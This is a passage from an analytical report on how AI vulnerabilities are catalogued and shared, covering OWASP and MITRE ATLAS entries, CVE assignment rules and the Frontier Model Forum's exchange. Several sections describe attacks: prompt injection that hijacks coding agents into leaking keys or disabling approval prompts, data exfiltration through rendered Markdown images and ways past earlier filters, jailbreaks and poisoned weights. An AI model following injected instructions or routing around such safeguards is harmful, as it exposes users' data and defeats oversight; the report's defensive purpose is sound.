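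| Unbounded consumption | 10 | 6 | Requests that run up costs or overload the service |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 | False output that people or software act on |
| Hidden context exposure | 7 | 8 | Leaks of instructions and other text that users are not meant to see |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | 9 | Flaws in the databases that supply a model with documents |
| Improper output handling | 5 | 10 | Passing a model's output to other software without checking it |

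Hidden context exposure was called "system prompt leakage" in 2025. The new name also covers descriptions of the model's tools and any documents the application adds to the prompt.

In December 2025, OWASP published a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* mentions goal hijacking and rogue agents as two of the new list's headings. According to Invicti, the older list is for models that serve as one component of an application, while the newer one is for models that act, using tools and memory that lasts between sessions. The developer of a coding assistant needs both. The recruiting product from the start of this report might have needed only the older list when it scored CVs, and both once it could send invitations by itself.

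### Expert votes and recorded incidents

OWASP ranked the entries in earlier editions by expert judgement alone. For 2026 it also collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. Steve Wilson, who co-founded the project, told ReversingLabs that the project then built classifiers to sort the records. The classifiers placed 6,639 under a heading, and the other 14% lacked enough detail. In the final ranking, the expert vote counts for three-quarters and the incident data for one-quarter.

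Sensitive information disclosure ranked similarly in the expert vote and the incident data, but prompt injection ranked very differently. Experts put it first, but it would not have made the top ten on incidents alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP says companies work hard to prevent prompt injection, so fewer successful attacks reach a public database. Invicti goes further and takes the low count as a sign that defences are working.

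The count may also be low because nobody filed a record. A public vulnerability database can easily miss flaws that vendors handle as quietly as they handled Comment and Control. The incident data therefore can't show whether prompt injection is rare because defences work or only looks rare because vendors don't record it.

Misinformation, by contrast, ranked low in the vote but high in the data. OWASP argues that experts underestimate it now that a model's wrong answer can trigger a tool call or change another program. The data sources may also explain part of the gap, since a database of harms will contain many wrong answers that users noticed but may miss conversations that were stolen without the victim noticing.

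Using incident records at all is an improvement, because readers can now see where they diverge from expert opinion. The list still measures concern more than frequency. A risk can also fall in the ranking because others have risen, which is how Invicti explains the drop in improper output handling.

### The image leak in each catalogue

Since 2023, Rehberger and others have found that one chatbot after another can leak data through the images it displays. This flaw shows what an engineer would learn from each catalogue.

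MITRE added the leak to ATLAS as a separate technique, "LLM Response Rendering", on 15 April 2025, two years and a day after Willison drew attention to the flaw in ChatGPT. By then several companies had already fixed it in their own products. The entry explains the mechanism clearly enough for an engineer new to the leak to understand in a few minutes, and includes a short example of the Markdown and the HTML it turns into.

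The entry does not name an affected product, cite a source or describe a repair. The *LLM Response Rendering* page on PromptRiskDB, an independent site that indexes ATLAS data, lists no mitigations for the technique. The *LLM Response Rendering* page in D3FEND, MITRE's companion catalogue of defences, repeats the description and includes an invitation to contribute the missing defensive information. ATLAS does have a general mitigation called "Generative AI Guardrails", which includes scanning a model's answers before users see them, but an engineer would have to find that entry and decide what to scan for.

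OWASP covered the leak earlier but less directly. One example in its entry *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* is a tool that summarises websites. Hidden instructions on a page make the model collect sensitive text from the conversation and send it to an attacker's server. The example doesn't explain how the text gets there, but the entry's further reading does. It includes a 2023 article on how Markdown images can be used to steal ChatGPT conversations and two posts from Rehberger's blog. The entry also recommends a strict content security policy, which was part of Microsoft's fix for Bing Chat, but as a defence against malicious scripts rather than images.

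The 2026 edition is more explicit. According to Invicti, the same heading now covers programs that automatically fetch outside resources named in a model's output, and it identifies them as a way for data to leak. But the heading, which Coralogix notes was second in 2023 and fifth in 2025, is now tenth, so a team that works down the list will reach it last.

The team might also look for the leak in the wrong place. The attacker gains control through prompt injection, OWASP's first heading, and the result is disclosure of sensitive information, its second. Two teams with the same leak could reasonably file it under different headings, and a team that retrained its model to resist prompt injection might leave the display of images unchanged.

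*Data exfiltration via Markdown image tags*, a guide from Archestra, which sells security software for AI agents, gives much more specific advice. It tells developers to fetch every image through their own server, so that the user's browser never contacts the outside site. It also tells them to allow only a short list of sites and to remove the part of the image's address after the question mark, where attackers often put stolen data.

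An engineer can test this repair by making the chatbot display an image from a test server and checking whether the server receives a request. The test also has to cover the gaps that defeated earlier fixes. The short list must leave out sites that strangers can use to receive data; Bard and ChatGPT both allowed such sites. Removing the end of the address is not enough, because Rehberger's trick uses a separate address for each character. Neither the ATLAS entry nor the 2025 OWASP entry contains these details, which often decided whether a fix worked.

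### Naming products and arriving in time

ATLAS techniques and OWASP risk headings omit product names partly by design, because each is meant to apply to many products and a list of every vulnerable chatbot would soon be out of date. ATLAS can describe affected products in its case studies, but readers have to check those separately. Neither catalogue lists which versions of a product have a flaw, so a company can't use them to scan its software, and neither alerts developers when their products match an entry.

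AVID, the AI Vulnerability Database, comes closer to recording single flaws. The AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance runs it, and volunteers submit the entries. One report names a language model that judged the neutral sentence "This film was filmed in [country]" differently depending on the country. AVID covers bias and poor performance as well as security. Krawczyk and colleagues found only 40 vulnerabilities on its website, all from 2022 and 2023, and ten reports, two of them from 2025. With so few recent entries, it can't serve as a warning system.

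ATLAS has become faster at recording new attacks. On 30 September 2025, seven weeks after Rehberger published his configuration-file attack on GitHub Copilot, MITRE created the technique "Modify AI Agent Configuration". It covers much the same attack, including switching off the setting that makes an agent ask for approval. The entry was part of a batch on agents that MITRE developed with the security company Zenity, and it was available more than two months before IDEsaster showed publicly how many coding assistants had flaws of this kind.

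MITRE followed it on 29 October with a mitigation that advises engineers to restrict an agent's tools once untrusted text has entered the prompt, or to require the user's confirmation. A tester can check this by planting an instruction in a document and seeing whether the agent calls a tool without asking. The advice closely fits Comment and Control. It had been public for more than five months when Guan published his account, but Anthropic, Google and GitHub had still not changed the basic design of their agents.

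OWASP can't react as quickly, since a year or more passes between editions. Its lists are more useful for deciding what a new product should defend against than for alerting the makers of existing products to newly discovered flaws.

### Whether the entries reach the people who build

The best argument for the catalogues is that they give people in different companies a shared vocabulary. Thoughtworks (2026), a software consultancy, reports that without one, teams often overlook security risks or reduce them to a "checkbox exercise", and it suggests using ATLAS to work out how someone might attack a product. A trainer can build a course around OWASP's ten headings. A customer choosing between two chatbots can ask both vendors how they handle each OWASP risk, and a vendor that expects the question has a reason to prepare an answer.

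The catalogues can also supply test plans. Cunningham and Dotter describe scripts that imitate attacks on AI systems, starting with prompt injection against a company's chatbot. The tester can swap in a different model and repeat the attack, which is a practical way for a developer to check whether its own product shares a rival's flaw. As of May 2026, MITRE planned to release the code publicly and connect it to Caldera, its tool for simulating attackers.

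Other organisations pass on OWASP's advice. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre, for example, draws on it in its guidance on model output, which tells developers never to run that output automatically. Such guidance probably reaches small companies that would not read a researcher's blog. OWASP's download figures are weaker evidence of reach, because they don't show how many readers build AI products or changed anything afterwards.

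Overlap between catalogues makes them harder to use. Longpre and colleagues found that organisations describe flaws and harms with different sets of categories, so information from one reporting system is hard to transfer to another. The 2026 OWASP list reduces the problem with an appendix that matches its ten risks to nine other frameworks, including ATLAS, CWE and OWASP's own list for agents. An engineer can now use a broad heading to find a specific technique. For the image leak, though, the ATLAS entry they would find lists no fix.

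Microsoft's experience suggests that listing a technique may do little by itself to prevent it. The company helped to launch ATLAS, and Cunningham and Dotter name it among the recent contributors. Yet Microsoft 365 Copilot leaked data through images in 2026, more than a year after the technique entered the catalogue. Researchers had found a new way around Microsoft's existing filter. A general description of the technique would not have revealed that gap, though regular tests of every trusted site on the filter's list might have.

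One company's failure can't show that catalogues have no effect, because nobody hears about the products whose developers read an entry and avoided the flaw. Researchers could measure the effect by choosing a flaw that entered a catalogue on a known date and testing for it in products released before and after, ideally alongside a similar flaw that no catalogue listed. No published study appears to have done this. No one appears to have measured what share of known AI flaws each catalogue covers, or how often two people would put the same flaw under the same heading.

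OWASP's comparison of votes and incidents is the closest to such a study, but it tests whether experts' ranking of risks matches the ranking derived from incident records. Krawczyk and colleagues' account of the AI Incident Database, a public archive of harms, is more discouraging. The database's editors can classify each incident by type of harm, cause of failure and other categories, but these fields are optional, and most records contain only basic facts such as the title, date and company involved.

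## Which AI flaws get a CVE identifier

Unlike ATLAS and the OWASP lists, CVE records name the affected versions of a product, so customers, security scanners and rival developers use them to identify particular vulnerabilities. A serious flaw in an AI coding assistant that people install often gets a CVE identifier, one in a hosted chatbot may not, and a jailbreak usually doesn't.

### From request to record

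Anyone who finds a flaw can ask for an identifier. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, the request goes first to the CNA whose scope best fits the product. That CNA is often the product's maker, and it decides whether the flaw is a vulnerability, meaning that someone could exploit it to expose or alter data, make a system unavailable, or violate some other security policy. If engineers could fix two flaws separately, each should get its own identifier.

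A CVE record must name at least one affected product, give the type or cause of the flaw, describe it in English and link to a public source. It should also list the fixed versions and classify the cause with a CWE entry. A CNA must withdraw an identifier it has assigned if nobody discloses the flaw publicly, so a company that wants to fix a flaw silently cannot keep an identifier for it.

Most records also carry a severity score from 0 to 10, calculated with the CVSS standard. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the standards institute NIST, republishes CVE records and may add its own score. One NVD entry covers a flaw in Claude Code that let too many commands run without the user's approval. GitHub, the CNA for that record, scored it 7.1, or "high". GitHub judged that an attacker could exploit the flaw over a network without an account and with little involvement from the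 user, and that a successful attack would expose data but not change or delete it. The NVD had not yet added its own score.

CVSS measures how bad a flaw is in one product, so the score stays the same whether one company has the flaw or ten.

Security scanners compare the affected versions in CVE records with a customer's installed software and warn the customer of any match. This works only if the product has the same name in both. At a forum that the CVE Program (2026) held in July, Aubrey Olandt of Red Hat said that inconsistent names and incomplete identifiers make matches difficult. Customers who use a hosted chatbot have nothing to scan or update, but they may still want to know whether a flaw exposed their data.

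### How the rules apply to AI

A CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) may not refuse an identifier solely because the flaw is in an AI system or a cloud service. The rules otherwise barely mention AI, so CNAs have to apply general principles to AI flaws.

Flaws in AI software that customers install are the simplest case. An inference server that runs an attacker's code has the same kind of vulnerability as any other server that does so.

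Flaws in hosted services also qualify, and their records must carry a special tag if every listed product exists only as a hosted service. But vendors have a good deal of choice, because the rules only recommend that a CNA disclose a flaw and assign it an identifier if the flaw could cause significant harm or other people need to act. OpenAI generally doesn't assign identifiers to flaws on its own servers (OpenAI, 2025), but Microsoft 365 Copilot received two identifiers in 2026 for leaking data through images. A CVE search for that pattern would find Microsoft's flaws but probably not the similar leak in ChatGPT.

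The CVE rules have no specific provision for model weights. A CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) may treat a product as vulnerable if someone has tampered with it to make it malicious, which could cover weights that an attacker has trained to misbehave when the input contains a secret trigger. If a weights file runs hidden code when a program opens it, the flaw is normally in the program or the file format.

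Model behaviour is the hardest case. A prompt injection that exposes private files plainly affects security. One such flaw in GitLab, a site for storing code, is CVE-2024-3303, which GCVE's *CWE 1427* describes as letting an attacker steal the contents of a private issue. A jailbreak that produces forbidden text may not affect security. The rules also advise CNAs not to assign identifiers to ways around an "inherently imperfect" detection method, unless the method is fundamentally ineffective or has a specific flaw in its implementation. A vendor could plausibly apply that advice to most filters against jailbreaks and prompt injection.

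Other rules make assignment more likely. A flaw can qualify even if no fix is available, and a CNA that can't reach a clear decision should assign an identifier so that people can discuss the problem. The CVE Board, which approves the rules, has discussed the need for precise guidance that separates vulnerabilities from weaknesses and exploits, according to its minutes. The board also supported publishing case studies of difficult assignments.

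### When the vendor is also the judge

Google, Microsoft, Meta and NVIDIA became CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) before the newer AI companies did. OpenAI had become one by November 2025. According to Callahan's *Anthropic’s CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery*, Anthropic became one on 28 July 2026, with authority to assign identifiers for flaws in the software, services and open-source projects it develops or maintains. Some security firms that study AI products, such as HiddenLayer, are also CNAs.

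A vendor knows its own code and can often assess a report faster than an outsider. But it also decides whether a flaw in its product enters the public record. OpenAI assigns CVE identifiers only to flaws that it considers exploitable and important, generally in software it distributes. Its policy excludes jailbreaks, misconfigurations, and fixes that only add another layer of defence. Two companies with the same flaw can therefore appear to have different security records if one has a narrower policy.

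Under the CVE rules, other CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) should accept a vendor's statement that its product has a vulnerability, but the person who reported the flaw can dispute a vendor's statement that it has none. Once a flaw is public, the vendor has 72 hours to decide whether to assign an identifier. If it refuses or doesn't answer, a supervising body called a Root has to judge the flaw. If the Root finds a vulnerability, it must have another CNA assign the identifier within 72 hours of learning of the refusal. MITRE acts as a CNA of last resort for such disputes and for products whose makers are not CNAs.

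This appeal is much weaker while a flaw is secret, because the 72-hour limit doesn't apply. It may help that, since August 2026, CNAs must offer a way to request an identifier without accepting terms that would prevent its assignment or publication. A CNA that requires such terms loses its right to decide first. The CVE Foundation's *Improving CVE* proposes a ticketing system that would let the people involved follow a disputed assignment, making it harder for a vendor to let a request lapse unnoticed.

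A CNA may also decline to assign an identifier to a default setting that is consistently documented and widely known. According to Vulners, a site that collects vulnerability records, the responsible CNA later rejected CVE-2026-35022, an identifier for Claude Code. It did so because Claude Code's help text warned users to run its non-interactive mode only in trusted directories, though such a warning protects only users who read it. Gemini CLI's similar trust in project files did get an identifier. The two flaws may differ in ways that justify the different outcomes.

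### How the known cases fared

The cases of shared flaws give a rough idea of how often identifiers follow.

| Case | Flaws or products | With a CVE identifier |
|---|---|---|
| ShadowMQ | 6 products | 4 when Oligo published |
| IDEsaster | More than 30 flaws | 24 |
| Command injection in coding agents (Black Hat) | 15 findings | 2 |
| Comment and Control | 3 agents | 0 at disclosure |

Four cases are too few to establish a general rate, but they suggest that ordinary faults in installed software get CVE identifiers more often than prompt injection does. The Black Hat findings are an exception, since they involved installed tools that mostly ran commands they should have blocked.

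The CVE rules explain why the ShadowMQ flaws got separate identifiers. Products that share vulnerable code must share one identifier, but products that use the same outside function unsafely each get their own, provided a safe way to use the function exists. ShadowMQ involved both, since some developers had copied code and all had used ZeroMQ's convenient but unsafe function. A CNA that can't tell whether two products share code should assign separate identifiers, so copied flaws tend to get separate identifiers unless someone has traced the copying.

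IDEsaster fits the CVE rules more easily because each developer could make its own assistant ask for confirmation. Anthropic instead addressed the problem in Claude Code with a security warning.

Comment and Control shows how much discretion vendors have over whether a flaw gets an identifier. Anthropic and GitHub had both treated the weakness as a limit of their products' design, and GitHub could have argued that the secret scanner Guan bypassed is inherently imperfect. But the flaws exposed keys, and some users had to change their settings or install a newer version. The rules recommend an identifier in those circumstances. After Guan published, someone could have requested one, which would have started the 72-hour deadline.

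### Why one number per product hides the pattern

An engineer at a rival company can learn from the record for CVE-2024-50050 that Meta's Llama Stack received data in a dangerous way, but the number doesn't point to the similar flaws in vLLM (CVE-2025-30165) or NVIDIA's software (CVE-2025-23254). The rules encourage the organizations that assign identifiers, called CNAs, to explain how identifiers are related where this is useful, but don't require them to list similar flaws in other companies' products. Researchers often make the connection by giving the group of flaws a name, as Oligo did.

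CWE is supposed to provide the connection. MITRE's *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology* lists four entries in the April 2026 edition.

| CWE entry | Weakness |
|---|---|
| CWE-1039 | A recognition system fails to detect or handle inputs altered to mislead it |
| CWE-1426 | A product does not properly check what a generative model produces |
| CWE-1427 | A product builds prompts so that the model confuses outside text with the developer's instructions |
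| CWE-1434 | A product runs a model with insecure settings |

Max Rattray of the security company Praetorian submitted the entry for prompt injection, CWE-1427, in June 2024, according to CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration*. A developer can now search for that entry, find GitLab's flaw and check its own product for a similar one.

But the entry is too broad to identify most patterns. The image leak, the poisoned settings file and Comment and Control can all begin with prompt injection, but each needs a different fix. Another CNA might reasonably file the image leak under CWE-1426, because the chatbot displayed a model's output without checking it. ShadowMQ belongs under CWE-502, the long-standing entry for programs that unpack untrusted data, along with many flaws that have nothing to do with AI.

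MITRE acknowledges that attacks on AI are still hard to separate from the weaknesses behind them. It also notes that many reported AI vulnerabilities come from weaknesses common to most kinds of software. The CWE project has therefore added AI examples to older entries, including those for SQL injection and code injection, as Cisco reports. This is technically sound, but it means that a search of the four AI-specific entries will not find all AI flaws.

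AI tools don't yet solve the classification problem. At the CVE Program's forum, Obinna Okeke of Bowling Green State University presented research in which language models were better at recognising vulnerable code than at choosing the right CWE entry. The models often found the correct family of weaknesses but chose the wrong entry within it.

### How many CVE records concern AI

*AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) gives the largest count. Maugeri built a system of AI agents to categorise about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025. Some agents proposed a category for each record, and others criticised the choice. The percentages are Maugeri's, and the approximate numbers are calculated from them.

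| Category | Share of records | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary flaws in software used to build or run AI | 1.05% | 1,340 |
| Flaws involving attacks on AI itself | 0.52% | 670 |
| All AI-related records | 1.57% | 2,010 |

Ordinary software faults accounted for twice as many records as attacks on AI. Records of attacks on AI began to increase in 2024, though some kinds of attack in NIST's classification hardly appeared. Maugeri recommends adding full advisories and other outside sources to the analysis, because a CVE record is often too short to show whether AI was involved in the flaw.

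Narrower definitions give far smaller numbers. Fluency Security's *State of AI Vulnerability 2025* (2025) counted four AI vulnerabilities in 2024, all prompt injections, and 13 in the part of 2025 it covered, three of them prompt injections. Radical Notion's *Anthropic Vulnerabilities*, a tracking page, lists 39 published CVE records for Anthropic's products alone, one of which attackers are known to have exploited. A long list can mean that a company's products are insecure, many researchers test them, or the company discloses more than its rivals.

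For rival developers, the important figure is the share of known AI flaws that have a CVE record. None of these counts measures it, including Maugeri's, which gives the share of CVE records that concern AI. Calculating it would require a list of AI flaws compiled independently of CVE, and no such list is close to complete.

### A numbering system under strain

A last-minute reprieve kept the CVE Program from losing its US government funding in 2025. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, reported in June that a protected budget line had secured the funding in January. *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that an amendment planned for the annual US defence bill would put CISA's role in the programme into law.

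Volume is now the more pressing problem. CNAs published 48,171 records in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026) reports a forecast of 96,000 for 2026. *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026) counts about 1,300 high- and critical-severity records from notable organisations in June, roughly 3.5 times the highest monthly total before Claude Mythos.

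AI tools find many of these flaws, mostly in ordinary software. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of them (12%). Participants in the July forum described large backlogs, duplicate reports and polished submissions about flaws that didn't exist. Some had seen the number of reports rise tenfold. At the forum, Jerry Gamblin of Empirical Security argued against panic. He said that CVE exists to name flaws, that a longer list partly reflects better reporting, and that only a small fraction of entries need urgent action. But staff still have to read every report to find that fraction.

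The NVD is in worse condition than CVE. According to an inspector general's report summarised in *Policy Pulse*, the NVD's backlog had grown from about 13,000 entries to more than 27,000 and could reach 60,000 in 2026. NIST's severity scores matched those of independent assessors only 12% of the time. In August, NIST asked for ideas on modernising the database, and Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek proposed four structural changes in *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI*.

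CISA published its own plan for better CVE records in September. *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) reports that experts doubted the plan, partly because it did not address the problem of software identifiers or include baseline measurements. *CISA Retires Weekly Vulnerability Bulletin in Risk-Based Pivot* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that CISA ended the bulletin the same month, after telling federal agencies to rank flaws by real-world risk. Anyone who relied on the bulletin to learn of a rival's flaws now needs another source.

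The CVE Program has also begun a six-month trial in which leading AI companies can become CNAs for flaws they find in other people's software. *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* requires human validation, a check for duplicates and a complete CWE classification. A participant may not assign an identifier to a flaw in a product whose maker is itself a CNA. For example, if OpenAI found a flaw in Gemini CLI, Google would still be the first to decide whether it got an identifier.

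Europe has built alternatives that depend less on the US government. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, opened the European Vulnerability Database in 2025. GCVE, a project of Luxembourg's incident-response centre CIRCL, lets approved organisations issue numbers without a central body allocating them. GCVE also gives existing CVE records a matching number, so GitLab's CVE-2024-3303 is GCVE-0-2024-3303. These systems would keep working if US funding failed again, but they don't resolve what counts as an AI vulnerability. A flaw with several numbers is also harder to follow unless every database links them.

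### Numbers for model behaviour, or a separate register

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues against assigning CVE identifiers to model behaviour. A CVE identifier should point to a distinct flaw that someone can fix, but any model may reveal training data or give a bad answer to a hostile prompt. Giving each case an identifier would only repeat that models have these weaknesses. NVIDIA compares a model to a database that runs whatever query it receives. If a website lets strangers write the queries, the flaw is in the website. NVIDIA sees one possible exception, for weights that an attacker has poisoned, because users can identify the bad file and stop using it.

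NVIDIA's position is a good argument against giving every jailbreak a CVE identifier, but it also supports giving identifiers to flaws in applications that let a hijacked model use tools and read secrets. Comment and Control was such a flaw and still got no identifier. NVIDIA's position therefore wouldn't justify the missing identifiers that matter most to rival developers.

Zafran, a security company, argues that missing identifiers slow repairs because defenders struggle to write detection rules or set deadlines for a fix when each researcher describes the same attack differently. That is plausible, but Zafran doesn't measure the effect. CVE records would also need to change to cover jailbreaks well. A record marks a version as affected, unaffected or unknown, which suits a bug better than a jailbreak that works in three of every hundred attempts.

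Cattell and Ghosh (2024) favour a separate disclosure process because problems in machine-learning models have to meet a statistical standard of proof, and many concern bias or trustworthiness instead of security. A separate register could record success rates and accept reports about bias and trustworthiness, but it would have to attract more contributions than AVID has and persuade vendors to check it. Security specialists whom Longpre and colleagues consulted wanted any new reporting system to be compatible with CVE and CWE so that their existing tools could use it.

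Members of Congress have proposed both approaches. The Secure Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, from Senators Mark Warner and Thom Tillis, would have required CISA to update the CVE Program for AI vulnerabilities or create a new process for tracking them. A House bill of the same year, the AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act, would have had NIST add AI vulnerabilities to the NVD. Neither became law. The NVD's backlog now makes the House plan look harder than it did in 2024. In January 2026 the security company Palo Alto Networks also proposed a vulnerability-sharing system designed for AI, according to Rootshell (2026).

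A new register organised by product would still hide which flaws recur across products, whatever kinds of flaw it accepted. CERT/CC's 2025 note on two jailbreaks is a better model because it covered several companies' chatbots in one entry, so a developer could see that its rivals had the same problem. But CERT/CC writes such notes case by case, and only after someone reports a flaw to it.

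## Sharing through the Frontier Model Forum and ISACs

Developers can learn from catalogues and CVE records only about rivals' flaws that are already public. Through a private exchange, a company can warn its rivals earlier, while it is still working on a fix. Banks and hospitals have such exchanges, called Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs). Six large AI developers have had a private exchange since March 2025 through the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an industry-supported non-profit, but they have published very little about what it has achieved.

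### How an ISAC works

An ISAC serves a single sector, such as finance, water or healthcare, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. Companies usually pay a fee to join, and they choose which staff receive confidential material.

Suppose a bank discovers that criminals are hiding instructions in invoices to steer the AI assistant that processes its payments. The bank sends its ISAC a description of the attack, a sample invoice and the addresses of the servers the criminals used. It can ask the ISAC to withhold its name. The ISAC's analysts check the report, remove details that would identify the bank, compare it with other reports and add advice. They then send an alert to the other members, who don't have to act on it but can search their records for the same servers and test their assistants with a similar invoice.

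Each message carries a label from the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a standard that tells recipients how far they may pass it on.

| Label | Who may see the information |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals who received it |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need it |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, and the organisation's clients who need it |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider professional community, but not the public |
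| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

The Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) label on a warning affects whether the warning leads to a fix. If a developer's security team receives a jailbreak marked TLP:RED, it can't forward the text to the engineers who train the model unless the sender agrees. If the jailbreak is marked TLP:AMBER+STRICT, the team can forward it to colleagues who need it, including those engineers and a team building the company's next product.

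An exchange like this works only if enough members send reports. Public evidence from finance and health doesn't show whether most members do, or whether they mainly read what others send. Membership figures count a bank that only reads alerts the same as one that reports every attack, and alert totals can include alerts that analysts wrote from public sources and government warnings. To show how much members contribute, an ISAC would have to publish how many of them submitted something each year and how much of it was new to the others.

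Even good figures from banking might not apply to AI. A bank that warns other banks is usually describing a criminal or a fault in software it bought, whereas an AI developer would often be telling competitors about a weakness in its own product. Anonymity would also protect an AI developer less, because the FMF has only six members, while a finance ISAC has many that could have sent a given report. A report about a flaw in Claude's tools would point to Anthropic even without the company's name.

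### The FMF agreement

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. One of its original tasks was to set up a secure way for companies and governments to share information about AI risks. It first tried this on a small scale by notifying researchers at other member companies about several jailbreaks that Anthropic had published and about OpenAI's threat reports.

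All the members then signed a voluntary agreement, which the FMF announced on 28 March 2025. The FMF had spent the previous year working out the scope and legal protections with the companies' experts and lawyers, according to its announcement, *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The agreement covers three categories of information.

| Category | What it covers | Examples |
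|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Weaknesses that compromise a frontier model's safety, security or intended function | Jailbreaks, adversarial inputs, poisoned training data |
| Threats | Attempts to gain unauthorised access to a frontier model or to manipulate it | Likely attackers, their methods, signs of an attack |
| Capabilities of concern | Things a model can do that could cause large-scale harm | Help with biological or chemical weapons, hacking, acting autonomously |

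Only the first category deals directly with flaws that recur in rival products, and it doesn't cover all of them. The FMF restricts the exchange to serious risks to national security and public safety that are distinctive to frontier AI. A jailbreak that makes several chatbots give directions for making a biological weapon plainly falls within that scope. The image leak might not, since the fault lies in how the application displays an answer. Comment and Control is harder to place, because it combined badly chosen permissions in three coding agents with a weakness that all current models share.

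*Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a May brief from the Frontier Model Forum, argues that a narrow scope helps by bringing together the teams who work on a particular risk and giving them only what they need. Reports that arrive without context or priority burden the people who have to read them, as software maintainers have found with flaws that AI tools report in bulk.

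The agreement also limits what recipients may do with the information. The May brief lists nine permitted uses, all for safety or security. If Anthropic sends OpenAI a template for a jailbreak that worked on Claude, OpenAI may test it on its own models, generate similar examples for safety training, improve its monitoring and repair any weakness it finds. It may not use the template to make ChatGPT better at writing code. Limits on use matter more when the recipient is a competitor, and a TLP label restricts only who sees a warning.

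The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) distinguishes this kind of sharing from incident reporting, in which a company formally notifies a public authority after a defined event. The FMF's exchange is voluntary and continuous, so members can discuss a near miss or an attack that nobody has yet used. At a NIST workshop in May 2026, the FMF said it plays no part in mandatory reporting.

### What the members have exchanged

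The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, published in February 2026, gave the first account of the agreement's results. Members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. They had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use" prompts, which are questions about biology or computer security that could have a legitimate or a harmful purpose.

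It makes sense for developers to exchange collections of jailbreaks, because a large collection shows the method behind the attacks as well as the wording of individual ones. They could also exchange attacks from the 2026 prompt-injection competition, whose organisers did not give developers the attacks on their rivals' closed models. Anthropic, for example, could pass the attacks on Claude to OpenAI and Google, if the organisers' terms allowed it.

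In its May brief, the FMF went further and reported "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", but it gave no example of one company fixing a flaw because another had warned it. The FMF has not published how many items the members exchanged, which companies sent them, how long warnings took to arrive or what the recipients fixed. Its description would fit six companies that each sent one jailbreak a year as well as six that exchanged new attacks every day.

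Of the missing information, the delay before members warn each other matters most, because a later warning saves less time. Nobody outside the Frontier Model Forum can tell whether that delay is days or months.

The FMF has good reason to keep jailbreaks secret, since attackers could use them, but that doesn't explain why it publishes no summary statistics. It could report the number of flaws shared in a year, the median delay and the percentage that led to a fix without revealing how any attack works or which product it broke.

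Two public cases show what such figures might reveal. In the first, CERT/CC published a notice in April 2025 about two jailbreaks. The notice named Copilot as affected but did not list Microsoft among the companies notified. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI already knew of the jailbreaks when the FMF announced its agreement four weeks before the notice, so any of them could perhaps have warned Microsoft through the new channel. It is not publicly known whether any did.

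In the second case, Comment and Control, Anthropic received Guan's report in October 2025. The agreement had been in force for about seven months by then, and Google and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, were both members. The attack still worked on their agents too. Anthropic may not have passed the report on, perhaps because it considered the problem a known limit of the design or thought it fell outside the agreement. Or it may have sent a warning that its rivals did not act on. A count of warnings sent would help distinguish these explanations, which call for different remedies.

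In November 2026 the FMF proposed a common severity rating for jailbreaks, similar to the CVSS scores for software flaws. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026), the proposal grades a jailbreak by how much capability it gives an attacker, how broad its scope is and how easy it is to use. Today two developers may rate the same jailbreak quite differently. If FMF members adopted the proposal, a company receiving a warning could see at once why the sender thought it urgent.

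### Who is outside the FMF

The exchange does not include SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), which makes Grok, or any foreign developer, such as Mistral in France, Cohere in Canada, or DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot in China. Meta is a member and has released open-weight models, but most other developers of such models are not members. The start-ups that build coding assistants on other companies' models are not members either.

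Many of the flaws in earlier cases therefore affected both FMF members and non-members. Of the six products in ShadowMQ, only Meta's and Microsoft's came from members. The other four were vLLM, SGLang, TensorRT-LLM and Max Server. IDEsaster affected members' products GitHub Copilot and Claude Code, as well as Cursor, Zed, Roo Code and JetBrains Junie from non-members. CERT/CC's two jailbreaks worked on DeepSeek, Grok and Mistral as well as on members' chatbots.

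Some developers outside the Forum may need warnings more than its members do. In the 2026 competition, Alibaba's Qwen3 VL was far more vulnerable than Claude Opus 4.5. But a warning can do less for an open-weight model, because its developer cannot recall copies already downloaded. The developer can still improve the next release and tell users to restrict the model's tools.

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) said it intended to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies. In May it was still working on this. There is no public sign that the trial has begun. The FMF's *Publications* page, whose latest entry dates from July 2026, lists neither an announcement of the trial nor a second progress report. A private trial could be under way, but there is no published procedure for outside developers to join it.

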